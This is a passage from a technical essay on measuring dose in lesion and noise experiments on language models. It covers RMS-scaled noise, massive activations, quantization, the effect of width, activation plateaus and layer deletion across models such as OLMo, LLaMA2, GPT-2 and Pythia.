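Matching by RMS can also introduce errors. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint on three texts: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74 or 75% for all three. The critical noise averaged 5.63 for the model trained on moral statements, 7.38 for the fables model and 6.94 for the Darwin model, measured on a coarser grid of five levels that stopped at 10.

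The model trained on moral statements also had smaller activations, with an average RMS of 2.21 compared with 2.42 and 2.45. Dividing the grid values by RMS reversed the result and made this model appear more robust than the others. The reversal came from capping critical noise at 10, the value given to the many layers that never fell below 60% accuracy within the tested range. Dividing 10 by 2.21 gives 4.5, and dividing 10 by 2.42 gives 4.1, so the model with smaller activations looks more robust at a layer where the experiment did not find either model's critical noise.

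A formula gives a linear probe's expected accuracy at any noise level, so there is no need to test a grid of levels. If item i is on the correct side of the decision boundary, at distance mᵢ, the probe still classifies it correctly under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ with probability Φ(mᵢ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging this probability over the items gives the expected accuracy. If all items had the same distance m, accuracy would fall to 60% when σ was about four times m.

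Reblitz-Richardson repeated the comparison with a formula based on these distances. With it, the model trained on moral statements was the most fragile in both raw units (2.90, compared with 4.11 and 4.63) and RMS units (1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87). But the evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the fables model in RMS units (0.44) ran from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

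The paper estimates that RMS matching removed about two-thirds of the gap. That figure compares a difference of 1.34 in raw units with one of 0.44 in RMS units. Dividing by an RMS above 2 would more than halve the difference even if the models had identical activation scales. The critical noise of the model trained on moral statements is 29 to 37% lower than the other models' before matching and 22 to 27% lower after it, so activation scale probably explains closer to a quarter of the gap.

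### When a few coordinates dominate the RMS

The RMS describes a vector well when its coordinates have similar sizes, but in large language models those sizes often differ greatly. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value above 100 that is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. These values occur in a few fixed coordinates and at a few tokens, typically the first token of the text and, in some models, punctuation or short common words.

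In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These two vary by only about 5% from text to text. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their means, perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero broke the model. The massive activations therefore act as constants that the model depends on.

Outlier features are coordinates that are large at many tokens. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the tokens. Using a nearly identical criterion, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with a massive activation. Massive activations raise the RMS enormously at a few tokens, but outlier features can raise it across much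 of a text.

A vector with 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest of size 1, has a mean square of (1,000,000 + 4,095)/4,096 ≈ 245 and an RMS of about 15.7. Noise at 10% of the RMS has σ = 1.57, which is larger than every coordinate except one. The vector's direction hardly changes, but the noise swamps any information in the other 4,095 coordinates. If the large coordinate had also been of size 1, noise at 10% of the RMS would have had a σ of only 0.1.

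Massive activations inflate the RMS, which makes noise scaled to it too large for ordinary activations. If the experimenter computes the RMS separately for each token, this affects only the few tokens with massive activations. If the experimenter pools all tokens, it affects the others too. Sun and colleagues list values for one LLaMA2-7B state with about 40,000 activations. These imply a pooled RMS of about 16, almost all of it from four activations. Noise at 10% of that RMS is larger than 99% of the activations.

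Pooling can reverse which of two models seems to have the larger activations. Assuming equally long text, the same calculation gives LLaMA2-13B a pooled RMS of about 7, less than half that of the 7B model. But its median magnitude is 0.4, twice that of the 7B model. The 13B model would therefore receive less noise than the 7B model if we matched by pooled RMS, and more if we matched by median.

Noise might also switch massive activations on or off. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced them to a feed-forward block whose output becomes massive when one fixed channel of its input is large enough, or in some models small enough. If noise pushed that channel past its threshold, the dose-response curve could jump instead of rising smoothly. The block's location therefore matters, but published findings differ. Sun and colleagues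 found that massive activations first appear after layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and after layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they start in the feed-forward block of the first layer in the LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models it examined.

### Do outliers appear because models are large?

Dettmers and colleagues found outlier features while studying quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Their simplest method divides the range between the largest value and its negative into 254 equal steps and rounds every number to the nearest step. The rounding error is noise whose size depends on the largest value, not the RMS. In the vector with one coordinate of 1,000, each step is about 7.9 wide, so all the coordinates of size 1 round to zero.

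They applied 8-bit rounding to models of five sizes and measured perplexity on C4. The table shows the resulting increases in log perplexity.

| Parameters | One scale per matrix | Separate scales for rows and columns | Separate scales, outliers kept at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 1.23 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1.3B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2.7B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 6.7B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
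| 13B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

With a single scale per matrix, rounding values to 8 bits did about ten times as much harm to the 13B model as to the 1.3B model, though it harmed the smallest model most. Keeping the outliers at higher precision removed almost all the harm, and the size effect with it, even though the method still rounded more than 99.9% of the values.

Dettmers and colleagues found that the share of layers affected by outlier features rose smoothly as perplexity fell. When they plotted the same data against parameter count, the share appeared to jump from 65% at 6 billion parameters to 100% at 6.7 billion. The number of outlier features also rose consistently as perplexity fell, but not as parameter count grew. The researchers concluded that model size was only one of several causes.

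In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested the role of training directly. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training settings, then measured how much task performance fell after 8-bit rounding. Performance fell by 1.36% with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.001, and by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1. Models also lost more if they had trained with more dropout, without a limit on the size of the gradient, or in the 16-bit format fp16 instead of bf16. In one layer they examined, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large with fp16 as with bf16.

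With the best settings, rounding changed the average performance of a 52-billion-parameter model by less than 0.3%, whereas OPT-66B had lost about 42%. The number format may also help explain why BLOOM-176B, trained in bf16, tolerates rounding better than OPT-175B, trained in fp16.

These experiments do not rule out an effect of size. Ahmadian and colleagues started with 410-million-parameter models but found that rounding did very little damage, so they moved to 6 billion parameters. Training settings evidently matter more in larger models.

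Later work shows that architecture also matters. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a modified transformer block that greatly reduces outlier features at 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold, and matches the loss of a standard design. Sun and colleagues added learned bias terms to the attention heads of a small GPT-2 model, which reached the same performance without developing massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that two alternatives to standard normalization also suppress massive activations without measurably worsening language modelling.

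*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) instead traces outliers to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, and attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay. This result and the finding that more weight decay made rounding less harmful may both hold, though they seem to conflict, because massive activations occur at a few tokens and rounding error affects all tokens.

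Training length may also contribute. *S2D* (2026) found that outliers became more severe from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three vision models with the same architecture and progressively longer training, although their training methods and data also differ. The pattern of outliers also varies between model families. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), outliers are more scattered in OPT-6.7B than in LLaMA2-13B or Mistral-7B.

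An experimenter therefore cannot judge from parameter count whether the RMS is a fair measure of scale. Two models of the same size and similar loss can have very different outliers, so the experimenter has to measure the activations of every model in the comparison.

### Alternatives to a single RMS

Suppose the large coordinate in the earlier example has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50 across inputs. Each of the others is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1. A nominal dose of 10% then produces different noise under different scaling rules.

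| Noise set to 10% of | σ on the large coordinate | σ on each ordinary coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| RMS of the whole vector | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Median magnitude | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each coordinate's typical magnitude | 100 | 0.1 |
| Each coordinate's standard deviation | 5 | 0.1 |

Scaling the noise by the median keeps a few extreme values from inflating the dose, but it barely perturbs the large coordinate, so the model keeps nearly all of any information that coordinate carries. Excluding outliers and taking the RMS of the rest has a similar effect but needs a threshold. A threshold in raw units has the same weakness as a fixed σ, and Ahmadian and colleagues found the threshold of 6 too high for all of their models.

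Scaling the noise separately for each coordinate handles differences in size between coordinates, if the scale is the standard deviation. Scaling by magnitude would give the large coordinate noise of 100, twice its natural variation, even though it is nearly constant. Massive activations are still a problem because they occur at so few tokens. A value of 2,557 at one token in a 4,096-token text gives that coordinate a standard deviation of about 40 across tokens. Noise at 10% of that has σ = 4 at all the other tokens, where a typical activation is about 0.2. The experimenter therefore has to treat tokens with massive activations separately.

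Per-coordinate scaling also ignores correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so their difference varies much less than their sum. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate perturbs the sum by 7% of its standard deviation and the difference by 32%. Much of the damage then comes from combinations of values that were rare in training.

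Covariance-shaped noise corrects for this. The experimenter estimates the covariance matrix C of the activations from many inputs and adds the noise:

ε = ρ C^(1/2) z

Here ρ measures noise relative to the activations' natural variation, not the vector's length. Each direction receives noise in proportion to its natural standard deviation, so both directions in the example get noise equal to 10% of their own standard deviation. If two models' activations hold the same information but differ by a rotation or by stretching along some directions, this rule gives both models the same lesion. RMS matching corrects for rotation but not for uneven stretching.

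Matching the noise to the activation covariance C requires much more data, though. With 4,096 coordinates, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and estimating them takes many more than 4,096 tokens. How much activations vary along a direction is also an imperfect guide to how much the model depends on it. A model may rely on a direction that hardly varies. This noise barely disturbs that direction, so the model can look more robust than it is.

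Normalization can also shrink the signal by different amounts when covariance-shaped noise has the same relative strength. At ρ = 1, the noise is as strong as the natural variation in every direction. In a vector with only ordinary coordinates, normalization shrinks the signal by 29%. In a vector that also contains the constant of 1,000, it shrinks the signal by only 0.3%, because the constant accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. Scaling the noise to the vector's length would equalize the shrinkage, but the ordinary coordinates would receive very different doses in the two vectors.

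## Width: why the same relative noise can do less harm in a wider model

Isotropic noise spreads evenly over the d coordinates of the residual stream, while a decision may depend on a single direction. At the same relative noise strength, a wider model has a smaller share of the noise along that direction, so it can lose less accuracy even if it has no redundant components.

### Noise along one direction

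Suppose a model chooses between two answers by the sign of u·h, where h is the activation vector and u is a vector of length 1. If h has RMS r, its length is r√d. With c for the cosine of the angle between u and h, the signal is:

u·h = c × r√d

Isotropic noise of relative strength ρ has a standard deviation of ρr along u, as along any other direction. Dividing the signal by the noise gives:

signal-to-noise ratio = c√d / ρ

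The model keeps its original answer with probability Φ(c√d/ρ), the same formula as for a linear probe. Normalization doesn't change this probability because it shrinks signal and noise by the same factor.

With c = 0.1 and ρ = 3, the ratio is about 1.07 at a width of 1,024, and a model that was always right before the lesion is right 86% of the time after it. At a width of 4,096, the ratio is 2.13 and accuracy is 98%. The half-effect dose, at which accuracy falls to 75%, doubles from ρ ≈ 4.7 to ρ ≈ 9.5.

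But this holds only if c is the same in both models. If c falls as 1/√d, it is 0.05 at a width of 4,096, and both models have a ratio of 1.07 and an accuracy of 86%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the distance from the data point to the decision boundary to change a linear classifier's label. In the example above, that distance is c times the length of the activation, so the required ρ is about c√d. The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, but for a random direction the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

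They tested four trained image classifiers by searching for the smallest harmful perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input. The theory predicts that its size is √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. The measured size averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction for subspaces between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension. The agreement is good, but they did not test subspaces as small as a single random direction, and they perturbed pixels, not activations.

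The derivation of c√d/ρ assumes a linear readout, a single decision and no further processing after the noise. Width can have a larger effect when a task requires several decisions. With ten in a row, each with fresh noise, the narrow model in the example gets all ten right 21% of the time and the wide one 85%. Choosing among 50,000 tokens instead of two answers requires a higher signal-to-noise ratio, but if c and the vocabulary are the same, the requirement rises equally at both widths. Further processing is harder to account for because later layers can suppress some perturbations and amplify others.

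### Measuring c in real models

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained transformers with eight layers and widths from 128 to 16,384. At three model sizes, they measured how well each weight matrix W aligned with its input x during training. For a matrix with d inputs, their measure is:

A = log_d [ RMS(Wx) / (RMS(W) × RMS(x)) ]

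If c is the typical cosine between x and a row of W, then A = 1 + log_d(c), so c = d^(A − 1) and the signal-to-noise ratio is d^(A − 1/2)/ρ. The table shows the effect of a fourfold increase in width when A is constant.

| A | c at width 1,024 | c at width 4,096 | Gain in signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.082 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
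| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.7 |

A starts at 0.5 because random weights have no relation to the data. Everett and colleagues tested two adaptive optimizers. With these, A in the readout layer later peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard scaling of the weights, and above 0.9 under two alternative schemes. In feed-forward layers, it never exceeded 0.8. Values were similar at all three sizes. If A stays constant as width grows, a fourfold increase in width should multiply noise tolerance by about 1.3 to 1.7, not the full factor of 2.

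These measurements can't rule out the full √d gain, though. With c fixed at 0.1, A would rise only from 0.67 at a width of 1,024 to 0.72 at 4,096, which could easily be described as "similar values". A also averages over all the rows of a matrix, while a choice between two tokens depends on the difference between two rows. Any part that all the rows share raises A but cancels in that difference, so it doesn't affect the choice.

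An experimenter can measure c more directly for a particular decision. At the last layer, u is the difference between the readout rows of the correct token and the highest-scoring incorrect token, scaled to length 1. In earlier layers, one can estimate c as gap/(|g||h|), where gap is the difference between the two tokens' scores, g is the gradient of that gap with respect to the activation h, and the bars denote length. This estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so it may fail if the response is strongly curved.

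Noise experiments on linear probes also give an estimate of c√d. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B, probe accuracy fell to 60% when the noise was about 15 times the RMS. Since Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, c√d was roughly 0.25 × 15, or 3.8, for those probes. At a width of 2,048, that corresponds to a cosine of about 0.08.

### What the theory of noise stability predicts

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, derived how noise passes through single layers. They start with an input X whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, and compare it with a noisy copy:

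Y = κX + √(1 − κ²) Z

Here Z is fresh noise and κ is the correlation between the two inputs. (Haris and colleagues write this correlation as ρ, which here means relative noise.) A normalization layer produces the same mixture from an activation with relative noise ρ if κ = 1/√(1 + ρ²). The stability of a layer is the average product of its outputs on X and Y.

In one analysed case, the attention weights make every token attend only to itself as the width grows. Stability then approaches κ times a constant independent of width. This agrees with the formula c√d/ρ, because a random input typically has a cosine c of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, so c√d stays near 1.

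With random attention weights, each token attends to a single random token, and noise can change which one. Stability is then κ times the probability that a token still attends to the same token after the noise is added. That probability depends on κ and the length of the text, but again not on the width.

Feed-forward layers with ReLU units, which keep positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, weaken the correlation further. According to their formula, a correlation of 0.5 between inputs becomes about 0.43 between outputs, after subtracting the mean output. This figure doesn't depend on width either.

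The theory therefore gives a baseline for networks that have learned no alignment between weights and activations. It omits residual connections and normalization, and real activations are far from random, so we can't use it to estimate how much trained models gain from width.

### Removing components at random

The same reasoning applies to a lesion that zeroes components at random. Suppose n units each add a contribution to one sum, and the contributions have mean m and standard deviation s. The experimenter zeroes each unit independently with probability p. The average sum after the lesion is (1 − p)nm. A contribution of size a adds p(1 − p)a² to the variance, and the average of a² is m² + s², so the total variance is p(1 − p)n(m² + s²). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives:

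relative error = √( p(1 + (s/m)²) / ((1 − p)n) )

When half the units are removed and s = 3m, the relative error is 9.9% for 1,024 units and 4.9% for 4,096. These figures exclude the halving of the sum, which is the same in both models.

This formula is equivalent to the noise formula. Random zeroing has relative noise ρ = √(p/(1 − p)), as in the dropout experiments, and the cosine c between the list of contributions and a list of equal numbers is 1/√(1 + (s/m)²). Substituting both gives a relative error of ρ/(c√n), which is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio with n in place of d.

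If positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, s/m may grow as √n, in which case adding units hardly reduces the relative error. A few dominant units have a similar effect. If one unit supplies half the sum and the rest share the other half equally, removing units with probability 0.5 causes a relative error of about 50% whether there are 1,000 units or 100,000. The number n should count only contributions that the lesion removes independently, so deleting a whole attention head counts as one removal even though it removes many weights.

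Relative error also describes how much the sum varies between random lesions. If s/m is constant, this relative variation is half as large in a model with four times as many units, so the narrower model needs about four times as many random lesions for an equally precise average. An experimenter who runs only one random lesion per model will see more erratic results in small models, and may mistake the effect of an unusually harmful lesion for fragility.

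### Activation plateaus

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the last token's activation early in GPT-2 small, rotated it in a random direction without changing its length, and measured the KL divergence of the output. For activations from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat area an activation plateau. If the rest of the network were a linear readout, the output would instead change in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

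Adding noise at right angles to an activation rotates it by an angle whose tangent is ρ, so 40 degrees corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.84. Noise at that level also makes the activation about 31% longer, which makes everything later layers add to the residual stream relatively smaller. Rotating the activation by the same angle without changing its length avoids this effect.

Part of the plateau comes from the choice of measure, since KL divergence grows as the square of a small change in the scores. But activations drawn from a normal distribution did not show the same plateau under the same measure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that artificial activations did not show it either when they were built from GPT-2 features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into separate features).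 A study of plateaus therefore has to start from activations that real text produces.

Heimersheim and Mendel also rotated activations towards those of other real texts, which changed the output at smaller angles than rotating in random directions did. Heimersheim later became less confident in this comparison. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) looked for a better baseline, because the uneven spread of real activations could alone explain some of the apparent sensitivity.

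*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses stricter controls. It mainly tests differences in mean activation between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The controls include isotropic random directions and average differences between randomly paired real activations. These average differences vary in the same way as real activations but do not represent a shared concept. The experiment measures the smallest rotation that takes the model off its plateau, first along each of two directions and then along mixtures of them.

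If x and y are the displacements along the two directions, each divided by the displacement that is enough on its own, the edge of the plateau fits the curve:

|x|^q + |y|^q = 1

When q is 2, a mixture of two directions needs the same total displacement as either direction alone, and when q is above 2, it needs more. In Gemma-2-9B, q averaged 2.42 for the matched-prompt directions, 2.05 for the random differences and 2.03 for random directions. For the matched-prompt directions, q was also above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

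At q = 2.42, an even mixture of two directions has to be about 6% longer than a displacement along one to have the same effect. If the curve extended to 100 equally sensitive directions, an even mixture would have to be about 1.5 times as long. Spreading noise over more directions could therefore weaken it by more than the linear formula predicts. This is an extrapolation from pairs, however, and the experiment did not compare sizes within a model family. The experiment also doesn't show whether directions between real activations are more sensitive than random ones, because dividing by each direction's own threshold removes that difference.

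### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did compare sizes. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value A on one prompt to its value B on the other:

h(α) = A + α(B − A)

They measured how far the final activation moved from its original value, as a fraction of the total change at α = 1. In trained models, this fraction often changed little near either end of the α range and jumped in between. They call the flat areas stable regions.

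The jump was steeper in OLMo 7B than in OLMo 1B, and it steepened with size across Qwen2 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Other model families except Gemma gave similar results. The c√d formula can't explain the steeper jump in larger models, because the displacement lies along one line between two real activations and does not spread over more directions in a wider model.

Depth could explain some of the trend. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. OLMo 7B is twice as wide as OLMo 1B, but it also has twice as many layers. Qwen2 1.5B and 7B make a better comparison because both have 28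 layers, with widths of 1,536 and 3,584, though their designs differ in other ways too.

Randomly initialized models responded almost linearly, and the jump became steeper as training progressed. The steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo 1B than in OLMo 7B, so the gap between the two models depends partly on the stage of training.

Whether a steeper jump makes a model more robust depends on the dose. Suppose two models both jump at α = 0.5, but the larger one jumps more steeply. The larger model will have changed less than the smaller one at α = 0.3 and more at α = 0.7. An experiment that tested only one dose could therefore find the larger model either more or less robust.

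### Dose rules that remove the width effect

One way to remove the √d factor is to confine the noise to a subspace that the task uses. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and add the noise σUz, where z has k independent standard normal coordinates. Define the dose as the length of this noise divided by the length of the part of h that lies in the subspace, and call it ρ_S. If the readout direction also lies in the subspace and has cosine c_S with that part of h, then:

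signal-to-noise ratio = c_S√k / ρ_S

The width d no longer appears, so two models with the same k and c_S receive equivalent doses. Dividing by the full length of h instead gives c√k/ρ. With k = 10, c = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, accuracy is 85% at any width. This version preserves differences in c, which is useful for testing whether the task accounts for a larger share of activation in one model than in another.

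The experimenter has to find the subspace the same way in both models, for example from activation differences on the same matched prompts, and test it on different prompts. Even with equal k, the comparison may favour the wider model if that model spreads the task over more directions. To check for this, the experimenter can replace the part of the activation in the subspace with its mean. If accuracy falls to chance in one model but not in the other, the subspace does not capture everything the second model uses for the task. Adding equal noise to a random k-dimensional subspace controls for damage unrelated to the task.

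Another option is a fixed displacement along a measured direction. If μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for two classes of input, the experimenter replaces h with h + α(μ_B − μ_A) for inputs of class A. At α = 0.5, the average class A activation moves to the midpoint between the two means, whatever the model's width. How many inputs change class then depends on α, the position of the decision boundary, and how widely the activations scatter relative to the gap between the means.

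Displacing an activation can also have effects that natural variation does not. The measured direction may include a normally inactive component that affects later layers when the displacement is large. Keeping α between 0 and 1 and checking that displaced activations resemble real ones from class B reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

An experimenter can test the role of width by applying both isotropic noise and one of these lesions to the same models. The isotropic half-effect doses should differ by the ratio of the models' c√d values, which the experimenter can measure beforehand, while the subspace doses should match when k and c_S do. If the wider model tolerates much more isotropic noise than this ratio predicts, or remains more robust under the subspace rule, the geometry of a linear readout does not fully explain the difference.

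## Depth: removing layers from models with different layer counts

Deleting one layer removes 8.3% of the layers in GPT-2 small, which has 12, but only 2.1% in GPT-2 XL, which has 48. If the larger model then loses less performance, this may simply be because it received a quarter of the dose.

### Four units for a deleted layer

An experimenter can measure the dose as the number of layers removed, the fraction of the model's layers removed, or the number of weights in those layers. A GPT-2 layer of width d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward block. That comes to about 7.1 million weights per layer in GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 30.7 million in GPT-2 XL (d = 1,600).

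| What the experimenter holds equal | Delete from GPT-2 small | Delete from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 1 layer | 1 layer |
| Fraction of layers | 1 layer (8.3%) | 4 layers (8.3%) |
| Number of weights | 4 layers (28 million) | 1 layer (31 million) |
| Contribution to the residual stream | Depends on measurements | Depends on measurements |

Matching by fraction removes four times as many layers from the large model as from the small one. Matching by weights does the reverse, and the layers removed from the small model make up a third of its depth. A researcher could probably make either model look more robust by choosing between these two rules.

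The last unit is how much the deleted layers change the residual stream, such as the length of their output relative to the length of the stream. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use an angle instead. With x for the stream entering a block of layers and y for the stream leaving it, both at the last token of the text, their angular distance is:

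distance = (1/π) arccos( x·y / (|x||y|) )

The distance is 0 if x and y point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. A layer whose output is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it rotates the stream by 5.7 degrees, a distance of 0.03. The two measures differ for a layer that only lengthens the stream, because its angular distance is zero. Normalization removes the extra length from the next block's input, but the outputs of later layers become smaller relative to the stream, and angular distance doesn't capture this effect.

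The choice between matching by fraction and matching by number depends on what the extra layers do. If a 48-layer model performs the same computation as a 12-layer one in steps a quarter of the size, four of its layers correspond to one layer of the smaller model, and matching by fraction is fair. If each extra layer performs a full-sized step of new computation, matching by number is fairer. Matching by measured contribution needs neither assumption, but it can hide why a deep model is robust. The reason may be that each of its layers contributes little, and this method controls for that difference.

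### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and in separate runs swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deletion, which suggests that the order of some neighbouring layers matters little.

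That range evidently leaves out the first layer. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model, whatever its size or family, and spread predictions thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues therefore treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues also deleted layers from Microsoft's Phi models, and list extreme sensitivity in the earliest layers as common to the families they studied. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

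The 2024 version of the paper by Lad and colleagues reported that deeper models were more robust. The 2025 revision drops this claim and lists as a limitation that the researchers did not isolate the causes of differences between models. That caution is warranted because one layer is a smaller fraction of a deeper model. In the four GPT-2 models, from smallest to largest, it is 8.3, 4.2, 2.8 and 2.1% of the layers. If harm were simply proportional to the fraction removed, GPT-2 XL would look four times as robust as GPT-2 small. The 7-billion-parameter model that showed no symptoms of aphasia after single-layer lesions should be checked for the same effect.

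The Pythia models allow a cleaner test because some differ in size but not depth. Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers, and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 32. A difference in robustness within either pair cannot come from the layer count, although it could come from width.

In an appendix, Lad and colleagues compare GPT-2 XL with the similarly sized Pythia 1.4B. Their measurements changed more smoothly from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that this is partly because it has twice as many layers, each of which can make a smaller adjustment, and partly because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has about 31 million weights, compared with 50 million in Pythia 1.4B. Deleting two layers from GPT-2 XL for every one from Pythia would remove the same fraction of layers from each model and a similar number of weights (61 million and 50 million). This matching would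 not correct for dropout, which exposes a model to missing activations throughout training and so might make it resistant to lesions at any depth.

### Removing blocks of layers

Gromov and colleagues start from the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. With x₀ for the embedded input and f_ℓ for what layer ℓ adds:

x_L = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_{L−1})

Each layer's input contains the output of every earlier layer, so deleting a layer removes one term from the sum and also changes all the later terms. Removing one term would hardly change the sum if the terms were numerous and independent. Since they are not independent, the deletion should be fairly harmless only if the stream leaving the deleted block is close to the stream that entered it.

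To remove n layers, they therefore measured the angular distance across every block of n consecutive layers and deleted the block with the smallest distance. They then usually "healed" the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the chance level of 25%. The table converts the fraction of layers they had removed at that point into a number of layers.

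| Model | Layers | Fraction removed when accuracy collapses | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 45–55% (range for the family) | 14–18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 45–55% (range for the family) | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 45–55% (range for the family) | 36–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | about 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | about 25% | 8 |

Within the Llama-2 family, the number of removable layers grows about 2.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the removable fraction varies by no more than ten percentage points. Most of the effect of model size therefore disappears when the dose is expressed as a fraction of layers. Models with the same number of layers can still differ in tolerance. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 all have 32 layers, but they collapse after losing between 8 and about 18 of them, depending on the model.

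Gromov and colleagues still describe the larger and deeper models as broadly more robust, and they suggest two reasons. The smaller models may be more overtrained, which would leave their parameters less redundant, and deeper models may be able to lose more layers in absolute terms. The second reason would explain a higher removable fraction if every model needed about the same number of layers to work. The Llama-2 results don't fit that assumption well, because at the point of collapse the 7B model still has 14 to 18 layers and the 70B model has 36 to 44.

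The collapse point also depends on which response is measured. In Llama-2-70B, removing any layers reduced scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), but the healed model's loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily until at least 80% of the layers were gone. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) objects that earlier studies gave this explanation without examining how deletion changes a model's behaviour. It also investigates how much of the lost ability realistic retraining fails to restore.

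These results also show a weakness of angular distance as a dose. The method removes the blocks that change the residual stream least, yet mathematics scores fell immediately. Evidently, a small change in direction can be necessary for a particular task.

However, angular distance reflects a difference that the other units don't. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which deletes the deepest layers except the last without measuring anything. For a given n, the two rules remove the same number, fraction and weight of layers. The simpler rule did far more damage to Llama-2-70B before healing, but the results were nearly equal afterward. Comparing only healed models would therefore suggest that the choice of block hardly mattered.

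Deleting a whole layer also removes its attention and feed-forward blocks together, which hides their separate effects. Tyukin (2023), in *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, skipped only the attention blocks of later layers in Llama 2. This made the 7B model 21% faster at generating a token and, unexpectedly, improved its scores on several benchmarks. Attention holds about a third of each layer's weights in that model, so the harm from deleting a late layer may come mostly from losing the feed-forward block.

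### Do deep models use their later layers?

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) examined Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It estimated each model's effective depth, meaning how much of its depth it uses, from cosine similarities in the residual stream and from the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activation into a next-token prediction. The models underused their depth across all the sizes, training methods and task types tested. The paper acknowledges that measures of effective depth still need better validation.

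Published model families usually become wider and deeper together, so comparing models within a family does not isolate the effect of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports training runs that varied depth at a fixed width. Individual layers in the deeper models were less useful, affected later layers less, and were more interchangeable.

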